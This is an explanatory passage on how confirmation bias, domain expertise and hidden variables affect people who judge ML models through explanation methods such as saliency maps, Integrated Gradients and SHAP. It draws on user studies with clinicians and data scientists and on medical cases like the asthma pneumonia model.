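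They compared two explanation methods. Plain gradients are the sensitivity scores of a simple saliency map, calculated for words instead of pixels. *Integrated Gradients* adds up this sensitivity along a path from a neutral input *x'*, such as a blank text or a black image, to the actual input *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

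The researchers highlighted the ten words with the highest scores. A total of 123 online workers then marked what they thought the model had answered, and saw its real answer before moving on to the next question, so that they could learn how it behaved. Each worker did 35 questions, and the researchers discarded the first 15 as practice. This is the share of the model's answers that the workers predicted correctly:

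| Model and passages | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Accurate model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Anyone who had tested only the accurate model on ordinary passages, as was standard, would have recommended Integrated Gradients. With the last-word model, where knowing the right answer did not help, plain gradients did better, and the 11-point gap on ordinary passages was statistically significant.

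The workers' mistakes also suggest belief bias. Without explanations, they marked the correct answer for the last-word model 48% of the time and the model's actual answer 16% of the time, even though they kept seeing what it answered. With plain gradients, they marked the correct answer 6% of the time.

But the highlights may have helped partly by showing people where to click, rather than by helping them understand the model. On ordinary passages with the accurate model, workers without explanations found the correct answer in only 46% of cases, which is poor for short passages that contain the answer. Workers with Integrated Gradients found it in 88%. The groups were also small, with about ten people for each combination of model, passages and explanation.

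A second experiment was closer to a real approval decision. Forty-eight workers saw the highlights from two models side by side and chose the model that they thought would perform better in practice:

| Accurate model compared with | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| The last-word model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| A smaller model, about 20 points less accurate | 85% correct | 52% correct |

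People easily rejected the last-word model with either method, and the methods did not differ significantly. When the alternative was the smaller model, whose answers were more sensible, people using Integrated Gradients did hardly better than guessing. González and colleagues note that earlier studies, including the one by Ribeiro and colleagues, had compared a good model only with one that clearly went against human intuition. Success in such a study doesn't show that people could choose between two models that both look reasonable, which is harder and probably more common.

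The workers also described how they thought the worse model would fail. In the harder comparison, about half of the comments on Integrated Gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients is still the more faithful method. If it is, the workers had trouble because the models used words that a person would not.

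Belief bias is the most likely explanation of the pattern, but it is unproven because the experiments did not measure what individual workers believed. Whatever the cause, in both experiments the method that looked slightly better in the easy condition was clearly worse in a condition where common sense was less useful.

### When she stops looking

Wason's students stopped testing once they felt sure, and a reviewer who does the same is less likely to see a fault. Suppose a fault is visible in 10% of cases. A reviewer who decides beforehand to check 20 random cases has a 12% chance of seeing none that show it, compared with 59% if she stops once the first five look sensible. There is little direct evidence about early stopping. In the gorilla experiment, students with hypotheses seemed more likely to give up early or not start, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 2.15, P =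 0.21, 44 students).

The "trust junk" experiment by Correll and colleagues suggests that people can also feel well informed just because they have seen a lot of information. The model in the experiment failed every Black man and passed everyone else. In the group that saw the least information, 8 of 28 people said important information was missing, a higher share than in either group that saw more. The people who saw everything were more satisfied with the explanation than the other two groups (34.2 against 26.4 on the researchers' scale). When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

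The results on fairness are less clear. The group with the least information rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the other two groups rated it 4.8, a significant difference. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant wrote that the model had "no racial or gender bias", although race and gender were the only features it used.

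Correll and colleagues designed the display to mislead without containing a false statement. It listed every column in the training data, which suggested that the model used them all. It also showed similar candidates with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model predicted that all Black men would fail. An ordinary dashboard, not designed to mislead, might do less harm. But a company that wants its model approved has an incentive to include an impressive accuracy figure and leave out the baseline it should be compared with.

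Information about what the model uses can have the opposite effect, as it did for the biased loan models in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. People who understood the models better tended to trust them less, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so understanding accounted for only about 8% of the differences in trust. The statistical analysis suggests that understanding reduced trust by making people perceive more bias. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Understanding had no significant effect on trust once the analysis controlled for perceived bias.

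Controlled follow-up experiments tested how people reacted to the biased model, which approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Replacing it with a model trained to approve men and women at similar rates lowered perceived bias by 0.33 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.44, which is how people should react. But changing only the display also had an effect. With the same model, a busier version with additional graphs lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations compared with a simpler one, and raised trust by 0.20. Changing the display therefore reduced perceived bias almost as much as removing much of the actual bias did.

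Some participants also called the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. They judged the model by its column names, as an expectation check encourages people to do, rather than by how much it relied on those columns. Participants also could not easily tell when they had understood the model well enough, because their sense of how well they understood it correlated only weakly (0.33) with how well they did.

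### When researchers choose the method that looks right

Expectations can influence the explanation method before any reviewer uses it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and wrote that the method's heatmaps were "better at reflecting distinctive features of the input image" than plain gradients. They also noted that the results for a translation model made intuitive sense, because the method linked the German "und" mostly to the English "and". Mucsányi and colleagues use both remarks as examples of confirmation bias. Even if the heatmaps outline objects more clearly, that doesn't show that the model used those objects, and a translation model could in principle get "und" from something else in the sentence.

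Scoring the comparison doesn't help if the score measures agreement with people. To evaluate CAM, the method on which Grad-CAM builds, researchers drew a box around the hottest region of each heatmap. They counted a success if this box overlapped by at least half (an IoU of 0.5) with a box people had drawn around the object. The box people drew depends on the picture and the label but not on the model. The horse classifier relied on a tag in the corner, so a faithful heatmap of it would score badly, while a method that ignored the classifier and simply found horses would score very well.

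Herman describes how such preferences could build up across a whole field. Methods whose explanations match people's expectations score better in user studies, so they are more likely to be published. Other researchers then copy them, without necessarily knowing how much of their success came from accuracy rather than from pleasing users. She calls an explanation *descriptive* if it follows the model as closely as its format allows, and *persuasive* if it gives up some of this accuracy to suit the user. Shortening a list of features so that people can read it is already persuasive in this sense, so the aim can't be to avoid persuasion altogether. She suggests producing the descriptive explanation first and then adapting it for people in a separate step, which would at least show how much accuracy the adaptation loses.

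Guided Backprop succeeded because of how its maps looked. They show crisp outlines of objects, and Mucsányi and colleagues recall that the maps looked like a breakthrough. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The plain saliency map, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed considerably. Guided Backprop still showed the outline of the bird in the picture after the whole network had become random, so the outline came mostly from the picture.

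The same paper trained a network on handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels, so it could learn nothing about the shapes of digits. Integrated Gradients still drew a recognisable zero, probably because its formula multiplies the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the difference between that pixel and a neutral starting value. The background is black, the same as the starting value, so only the digit's pixels can get a score.

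Even these checks involve an expectation that a random network has nothing to explain, which is not quite true. Mucsányi and colleagues mention that a random image network with only its last layer trained can reach 4% accuracy on a thousand categories, where guessing would give 0.1%. They therefore ask only that a map change noticeably when the model does. A method that passes could still be wrong about the model in other ways.

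### When an expectation counts as evidence

A reviewer should still use what she knows. Felin and colleagues argue that data mean nothing without some idea of what to look for, and a heatmap means little to someone who doesn't know where the lungs are. Yanai and Lercher agree that background knowledge is necessary, but distinguish it from the hypothesis someone is testing. In a model review, anatomy is background knowledge, and "this model is sound" is the hypothesis.

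Background knowledge improves the judgement because features that predict equally well can differ greatly in how far they deserve trust. Take respiratory rate and bed number in the intensive-care model, and suppose that both predict death equally well in the training data. The physician is 99% sure beforehand that respiratory rate has a lasting connection with the risk of death, and gives bed number a 5% chance. Suppose also that 90% of features with a lasting connection would predict this well, and 10% of features without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that bed number has a lasting connection is

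$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

while respiratory rate comes out at 99.9%. A reviewer who ignored medicine and started from 50% for both would arrive at 90% for both, and would let bed number through.

A specialist's knowledge is less useful if it is wrong or if the model has found something new. The dermatologist wondered whether the model had found something new in the skin around moles. These experiments tested lay people and students, so they don't show whether specialists are less prone to bias.

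A reviewer's reasoning becomes circular when she uses the same expectation to judge both whether the explanation is faithful and whether the model is sound. She accepts a heatmap as accurate because it marks the lungs, then takes it as proof that the model uses the lungs. If the heatmap marks the collarbones, she concludes that the explanation method has failed and sets the heatmap aside, so no heatmap could count against the model.

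Invented numbers show how far this can lead. Suppose that 80% of models are sound, so the odds are 4 to 1 before the review. A heatmap looks sensible 90% of the time if the model is sound and 60% of the time if it is faulty. Each sensible heatmap then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each odd one multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The reviewer looks at ten heatmaps from a faulty model, and six look sensible, as one would expect. If she counts all ten, and they are independent of each other, the odds are

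$$4 \times 1.5^6 \times 0.25^4 \approx 0.18$$

which is a 15% chance that the model is sound. If she blames the method for the four odd heatmaps and counts only the other six, the odds are 4 × 1.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 46, or a 98% chance. She may have had a decent excuse for each of the four, because heatmaps do go wrong. But if the method really fails on four pictures out of ten, some of the sensible heatmaps are probably failures too, and she had no reason to question those.

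## Does domain expertise protect a reviewer from confirmation bias?

Knowing some anatomy lets a reviewer object when a pneumonia model's heatmap marks the collarbones, but it also gives her expectations that can bias her judgement. Someone with no medical training doesn't have those expectations, but wouldn't recognise the error either.

Experience building models might also help, because it could make even a reviewer who knows no medicine more suspicious of explanations. Researchers have studied both kinds of expertise, and neither gives full protection. In the *JAMA* experiment, for example, heatmaps that marked bones did not reliably stop the biased models from misleading clinicians.

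### Doctors and students judge butterflies and X-rays

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, compared 22 doctors with 22 computer-science students on three tasks. They controlled who was an expert by giving or withholding a short lesson:

- **Male or female monarch butterfly.** Only the students learned that males have black spots on their hindwings, so the students were the experts.
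- **Monarch or viceroy butterfly.** Both groups learned that viceroys have horizontal lines on their hindwings, so everyone was an expert.
- **Pneumonia or collapsed lung on a chest X-ray.** Nobody had a lesson, so the doctors were the experts.

The participants imagined they were advising a company or a regulator. In each task they saw four pictures, each supposedly classified by a different model with 97% accuracy. They classified each picture themselves, looked at an explanation of the model's prediction, and chose one of five answers, which the researchers scored from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

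The models did not exist, so the researchers drew the highlighted regions by hand, on either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one. They also gave each explanation an *F-score*, the share of slightly altered copies of a picture on which the explanation's simple formula gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. Participants had learned to read this score as a measure of faithfulness. The scores were extremely high (such as 0.95) or extremely low (such as 0.05), and each participant saw all four combinations of score and highlight.

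A careful reviewer would use the score first. If it is 0.95, the highlight describes the model, so she should recommend a model with a sensible highlight and reject one with an odd highlight. If it is 0.05, the highlight tells her almost nothing about the model, and its position shouldn't affect her rating. The table shows how many points each change added to the average rating:

| Group and task | Sensible instead of odd highlight, high score | Sensible instead of odd highlight, low score | High instead of low score, sensible highlight | High instead of low score, odd highlight |
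|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Experts: students, male or female | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Experts: students, monarch or viceroy | 1.63 | 1.47 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Experts: doctors, monarch or viceroy | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Laypeople: doctors, male or female | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Laypeople: students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

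For the experts, all eight differences between sensible and odd highlights were statistically significant, and none of the differences between high and low scores was. For the laypeople, only the 0.80 difference was significant. Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the claim about experts is much stronger. The claim about laypeople depends on the doctors who judged butterflies, since the students who judged X-rays did not clearly follow either cue.

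The second column is the best measure of bias, because a highlight with a low score describes almost nothing about the model and should make no difference. Such highlights still raised the experts' ratings by about 1 to 1.5 points. The doctors did take some account of the score, since a sensible highlight on an X-ray raised their ratings by about 40% less when the score was low, but the effect should have nearly disappeared. One doctor wrote that the heatmap mattered more than "any F value stats".

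The results also suggest that this bias doesn't take years of practice to develop. Students who had just learned one rule about butterflies behaved much like doctors looking at X-rays. The doctors paid attention to the score when they couldn't tell male butterflies from female ones.

Han and colleagues are too generous when they write that the laypeople "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness". An odd highlight with a high score is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a model is bad. The laypeople rated such models about the same as models with a sensible highlight and a high score, so they would have let these faults through. One student explained the difficulty with the lungs: "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

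### How far the butterfly experiment can be trusted

Han and colleagues excluded participants who didn't fit the role of expert or layperson. They kept only experts who classified all four pictures correctly, which left 17 of the 22 doctors for the X-rays. According to the paper, they kept only laypeople who got all four wrong. But someone guessing between two options would get all four wrong only one time in 16, and the appendix lists 20 of 22 doctors and 18 of 22 students as remaining in the lay groups. They may have excluded only the laypeople who got all four right.

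They also ran 36 statistical tests and corrected for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives 0.0014. The paper prints 0.0001, apparently by mistake, because the results it marks as significant fit 0.0014. At the printed threshold, five of the experts' eight significant results would remain significant, but the laypeople's only significant result would not.

A bigger limitation is that the explanations were artificial. Reviewers seldom get a single score for how faithful an explanation is, and participants may not have understood what a score of 0.05 implied. A layperson without such a score would have almost no basis for judging an explanation.

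*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), a small interview study that used explanations from real methods, suggests the same. The researchers showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses two explanations of the same correct warning about a patient. In one case, the first explanation listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the second did not include it among its three factors. The clinicians did not mind such differences much as long as the warning was accurate, and their trust depended partly on whether the system agreed with their own reasoning. But when two explanations of one prediction name different factors, at least one of them is incomplete or wrong, and knowing that the warning was correct doesn't help a reviewer tell which.

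### Data scientists and a faulty census

People who build models know more about how data and explanations go wrong, so they might be more likely to treat a strange pattern as a warning. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

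Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

$$g(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Because each curve depends on only one feature, a reviewer can look at a complete plot of it. Participants explored the data, the model and the charts, and then answered questions about the features with problems:

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
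|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| The same information twice | Included education both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
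| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on only 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The first four problems were in the features, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though the researchers asked directly about each of these features and counted any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing as noticing the problem. Participants were still fairly sure that they understood the charts (5.6 on a seven-point scale) and that the explanations were reasonable (5.0).

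The invented ages produced a sharp peak in predicted income at 38. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" But the model had learned from the same altered ages, so this agreement could show only that SHAP had described the pattern correctly. To find the fault, the participant had to ask why so many high earners were exactly 38.

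Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to mention a suspicion. Across the whole survey, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two thirds in favour.

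Many participants used stories to justify the model. One, who had seen scrambled charts, wrote that a college education, a full-time private job, a civilian spouse and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who had seen the real charts, thought the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more because they were likely to inherit assets. Yet only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant on the charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the global summary.

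People who had used machine learning for longer were better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model. But experience was only weakly related to doubts about the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and about the model (−0.27), or about 3% and 7% of the variation. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis. A participant with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in the scrambled charts, while one with two months of experience worried about the peak in the late thirties.

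Explanation charts may encourage quick answers. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static explanation charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without explanation tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, nor did previous experience with machine learning, according to an exploratory analysis. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical.

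### Novices trust the charts and experts trust themselves

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices in data science use SHAP to study who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Participants thought aloud and could write their own code. The researchers defined expertise mainly by a test of AI knowledge, on which experts scored at least 67% and novices between 33% and 66%. All participants were between 21 and 30 years old, so none of the experts had decades of practice.

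The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model and the data. They studied its charts closely, went back to them before answering questions, and often used them as their only evidence. This misled them when they misread a chart. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, the opposite of what happened on the *Titanic*, and then thought an individual prediction agreed with that.

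The experts formed hypotheses first and used SHAP to check them. They looked at one chart of each type and skimmed the rest, and some stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough. When they doubted a chart, they wrote code to check it another way. This is an advantage in a model review because an independent test can expose a wrong explanation.

But the experts' doubts were often misplaced. Some SHAP charts showed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual data points. Only two experts correctly traced the problem to the data and the model. Several blamed SHAP instead and took this as a further reason not to use it, so they dismissed a correct warning.

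The novices correctly answered 80.9% of ten questions about the data and model, and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and large differences within each group, this gap could easily be chance. Remembering the charts also helped people answer the questions. Naqvi and colleagues reasonably attribute the result to different styles of work more than to ability. Still, the result suggests that greater expertise gave no clear advantage in reading the explanations.

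### Clinicians who received bad explanations or bad advice

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians in China a model's insulin recommendations. The four junior clinicians had one to three years of experience, and the others had a few years more. When the clinicians saw the recommended dose with a normal explanation, their average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 to 0.89 units, mostly because the junior clinicians improved.

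For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that features appeared with other features' contributions. Each clinician made decisions on the same cases without AI, with the AI's dose alone, and with both the dose and the faulty explanation. The benefit from explanations, measured by a combination of accuracy and confidence, shrank or turned into harm, and the effect was worst for junior clinicians. This suggests that experience helps people resist a nonsensical explanation, but each group had only four people, and everyone went through the three steps in the same order.

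The explanations in this study also show how expertise can hide a fault before a reviewer sees anything. He and colleagues did not use the attribution scores as they came. Their software chose the scores that made this total smallest:

$$\text{misfit to the model's outputs} + \sum_k \lambda_k \times \text{violation of medical rule } k$$

The weight λ controls how strongly the software enforces each rule. One rule discourages explanations in which a rise in blood glucose counts towards a lower insulin dose. With all the rules in place, the overlap between the experts' chosen factors and the explanation's top ten items rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the insulin model. If the model did lower the dose when glucose rose, this rule would make that dangerous behaviour harder to see.

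Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested wrong advice with explanations that looked sensible. They asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The recommendations were also invented, and one in three was wrong. Some came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. These are the average scores when the recommendation was wrong, with the score for unaided decisions for comparison:

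| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, meaningless explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Wrong recommendation, patient's features | 0.262 |

Decisions were worst when the advice came with the list of features, the only explanation with a score significantly below that of unaided decisions. Familiar facts may have made the bad advice more persuasive, but this is uncertain because the score with the features was not significantly lower than the score for advice with no explanation. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the list may have been harmful because it was easy to read and contained little information.

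Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. But the more familiar clinicians also chose slightly worse treatments and were slightly more confident. Rejecting a model's recommendations is therefore not by itself a sign of good judgement, especially when they are right two times out of three.

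Evidence from dermatology is more encouraging. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice and explanations. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But a physician can check the advice against her own diagnosis, and she has no similar way to check an explanation of what a model used.

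### Which expertise helps with which part of the check

Domain experts are most useful for judging whether a model should use a feature, once other evidence has shown that it does. In the butterfly and X-ray tasks, people who knew the subject were clear in rejecting models whose explanations were faithful but highlighted something odd, while laypeople were not. Domain experts are much less reliable at judging whether an explanation is faithful, because a sensible highlight impresses them even when they have been told that it describes almost nothing about the model.

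Only someone who can test the model can answer that second question. Data scientists have the skills, but the census experiment shows that they often don't use them when they can easily make sense of a chart. Their experience helps mainly if they run a test that is independent of the explanation, as some of the *Titanic* experts did.

Data science and domain knowledge work best together for finding faults in the data. A data scientist may recognise that 38 is the average age and suspect that someone filled in missing values with it. An economist may know that incomes don't normally jump at 38 and then fall back. Either could notice the problem, but the data scientist is better placed to trace the fault and the economist to judge whether the pattern could be real.

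Naqvi and colleagues also recommend combining novices and experts, because novices examined details that experts skipped. They suggest that team members write down their interpretations separately before discussing them, so that the experts' scepticism doesn't silence the novices. This is sensible, but participants in the study worked alone, so the study could not test whether such a team would find more faults.

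## How can a hidden variable mislead the reviewer?

Even a team with a physician and a data scientist can judge only the features it sees. If a variable missing from the data determines what a feature means, the team can be right that a model relies on the feature and still approve a dangerous model or reject a sound one.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But another program learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

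Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, the doctors thought about the rule and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The inputs did not include the treatment, so the model could not separate two effects of asthma:

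- asthma → higher risk of death
- asthma → intensive care (not recorded) → lower risk of death

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary treatment, compared with 10% of those without asthma. If all asthma patients get intensive care, and this cuts their risk to a quarter, 5% of them die. The model correctly learns that asthma patients die half as often as others. A faithful explanation will show this pattern, and a test on more records from the same hospitals will confirm it, with about 50 deaths among 1,000 asthma patients. But if the hospitals start using the model to decide whom to send home, these patients will no longer get intensive care, and about 200 of the 1,000 will die.

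The 5% is useful for some purposes, such as estimating how many deaths to expect if hospitals keep treating patients as before. But it can't show who needs treatment, because it is the risk of death with treatment.

The doctors noticed the rule because it contradicted what they knew. With less intensive care, the fault would have been harder to see. If only a share *s* of the asthma patients get it, the death rate in the records is

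$$20\% - 15\% \times s$$

| Asthma patients in intensive care | Asthma patients who die | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | Asthma halves the risk |
| Two thirds | 10% | Asthma makes no difference |
| Half | 12.5% | Asthma raises the risk slightly |
| None | 20% | Asthma doubles the risk |

When half of the patients are in intensive care, the model rates asthma as dangerous, as the doctors do. A reviewer would probably approve the model, although it underestimates the risk without intensive care by more than a third.

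The researchers decided against using the neural networks. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially good care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could fix this by changing the weight on asthma.

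Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. Like the additive model in the census experiment, it has a separate curve for each feature, plus charts for a few pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

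They suggest that experts either delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, deleting it would make the model predict roughly the same 10% risk for asthma patients as for everyone else, which is half their risk with ordinary treatment. To redraw it correctly, the experts would have to get the 20% figure from another source, because the records contain no asthma patients who had ordinary treatment. Hospitals usually can't collect such data, since it would be unethical to withhold care from patients at random.

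### What a priest's visit indicates

Intensive care is a step between asthma and survival. A hidden variable can also be a *common cause*, which affects both the feature and the outcome, so that the feature predicts the outcome without having any effect on it. The priest's visit that predicted death in intensive care is an example:

- hopeless condition → priest's visit
- hopeless condition → death

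Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are in a hopeless condition, and 80 of them die. A priest visits half of the 100, and those he visits are as likely to die as those he doesn't. Of the other 900 patients, 45 die, and the priest visits 18 for unrelated reasons. In total, he visits 68 patients, of whom about 41 (60%) die. Of the patients he doesn't visit, 9% die. If the hospital hires a chaplain who visits everyone, a model that relies on these visits will predict a 60% risk for every patient, although only 12.5% of them die.

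The case comes from *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020). They trained a neural network on records of over 21,000 intensive care stays and deliberately skipped the usual step of having experts select the variables. The network received every event in the patients' charts, laboratory results and fluid records, which came to 31,913 possible inputs. Instructions about resuscitation and the transfer of consent to a next of kin were highly indicative of death, as was the priest's visit.

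Deasy and colleagues call these events "tautologies" and suggest that a clinician could ignore them and consider the next most important events. This would make the list more useful, but the prediction would still depend on the priest.

These events also make the model's accuracy harder to interpret. After 48 hours of data, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for two standard scores of how ill a patient is. Those scores use mainly physical measurements, while the model also had access to decisions that staff make when they expect a patient to die. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the staff's own predictions.

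A reviewer will notice a priest in a list of medical features. A hidden variable is harder to notice in breast cancer, where the rate of cell division affects thousands of genes that look like reasonable features.

### When an expected feature carries something else

Any physician would expect a model of deaths from pneumonia to use blood urea nitrogen. In Caruana and colleagues' data, most patients had a value of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The column is therefore partly a *proxy* for the doctor's impression, which means it predicts well because it carries information about another variable.

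The heart rate column is an even clearer case. It was 0 for 91% of the patients, and no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. A 0 meant only that someone had considered the patient's heart rate normal or had not measured it. A reviewer who saw "heart rate" on a ranked list of features would approve it. Caruana and colleagues found the problem because the model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and they admit it isn't clear what the model should predict for rates between 40 and 120. A hospital that recorded every patient's heart rate would need those predictions most of the time.

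An X-ray has no columns to inspect, and a heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted area made the difference. Suppose that two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. Hospital A treats the more serious cases, so 600 of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 100 at hospital B. The hospitals also use different machines, which give the lungs a slightly different texture in the picture:

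- hospital → X-ray machine → texture of the lungs in the picture
- hospital → share of patients with pneumonia

A model that recognises only the texture, and answers "pneumonia" for every picture from hospital A, correctly classifies 600 patients at hospital A and 900 at hospital B. That is 75% of all patients, while a model that never answered "pneumonia" would be correct for 65%. The heatmap marks the lungs, as the reviewer expects, and it is faithful because the model does use that part of the picture. But within either hospital, the model can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. If a third hospital used the same machine as hospital A but only 10% of its patients had pneumonia, the model would misclassify the other 90%.

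### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that nobody can recognise a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to do this on three large collections of chest X-rays from patients who had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks were almost always right, even on a collection they had not been trained on. They also worked on other images, including chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

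Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks were using something that differs between the groups on average, such as body weight or disease. They trained models on this information alone, and also removed some of it from the X-rays:

| Information available | AUC for recognising race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same collection as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different collection | 0.91–0.98 |
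| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray of a patient with no disease findings | 0.91–0.95 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, evened out | 0.94–0.96 |

None of these explanations accounts for the result. The networks also did well when all the pictures came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between machines can't fully explain it.

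The researchers could not trace the information about race to any particular part of the picture either. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well when given only a ninth of the picture. When the researchers covered the areas that saliency maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The networks could also recognise race in pictures filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. If a diagnostic model relied on race, its heatmap could still highlight the right place, and a reviewer looking at it would have no way of noticing the reliance on race.

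Gichoya and colleagues showed that a model can recognise a patient's race, but not that diagnostic models use it. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models wrongly classify Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men. Gichoya and colleagues think that recognising race could lead to such disparities, but they did not test this.

One of their results also suggests that disease may play some part. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. The AUC may have dropped because there were fewer training pictures, or because the network could no longer use differences in disease.

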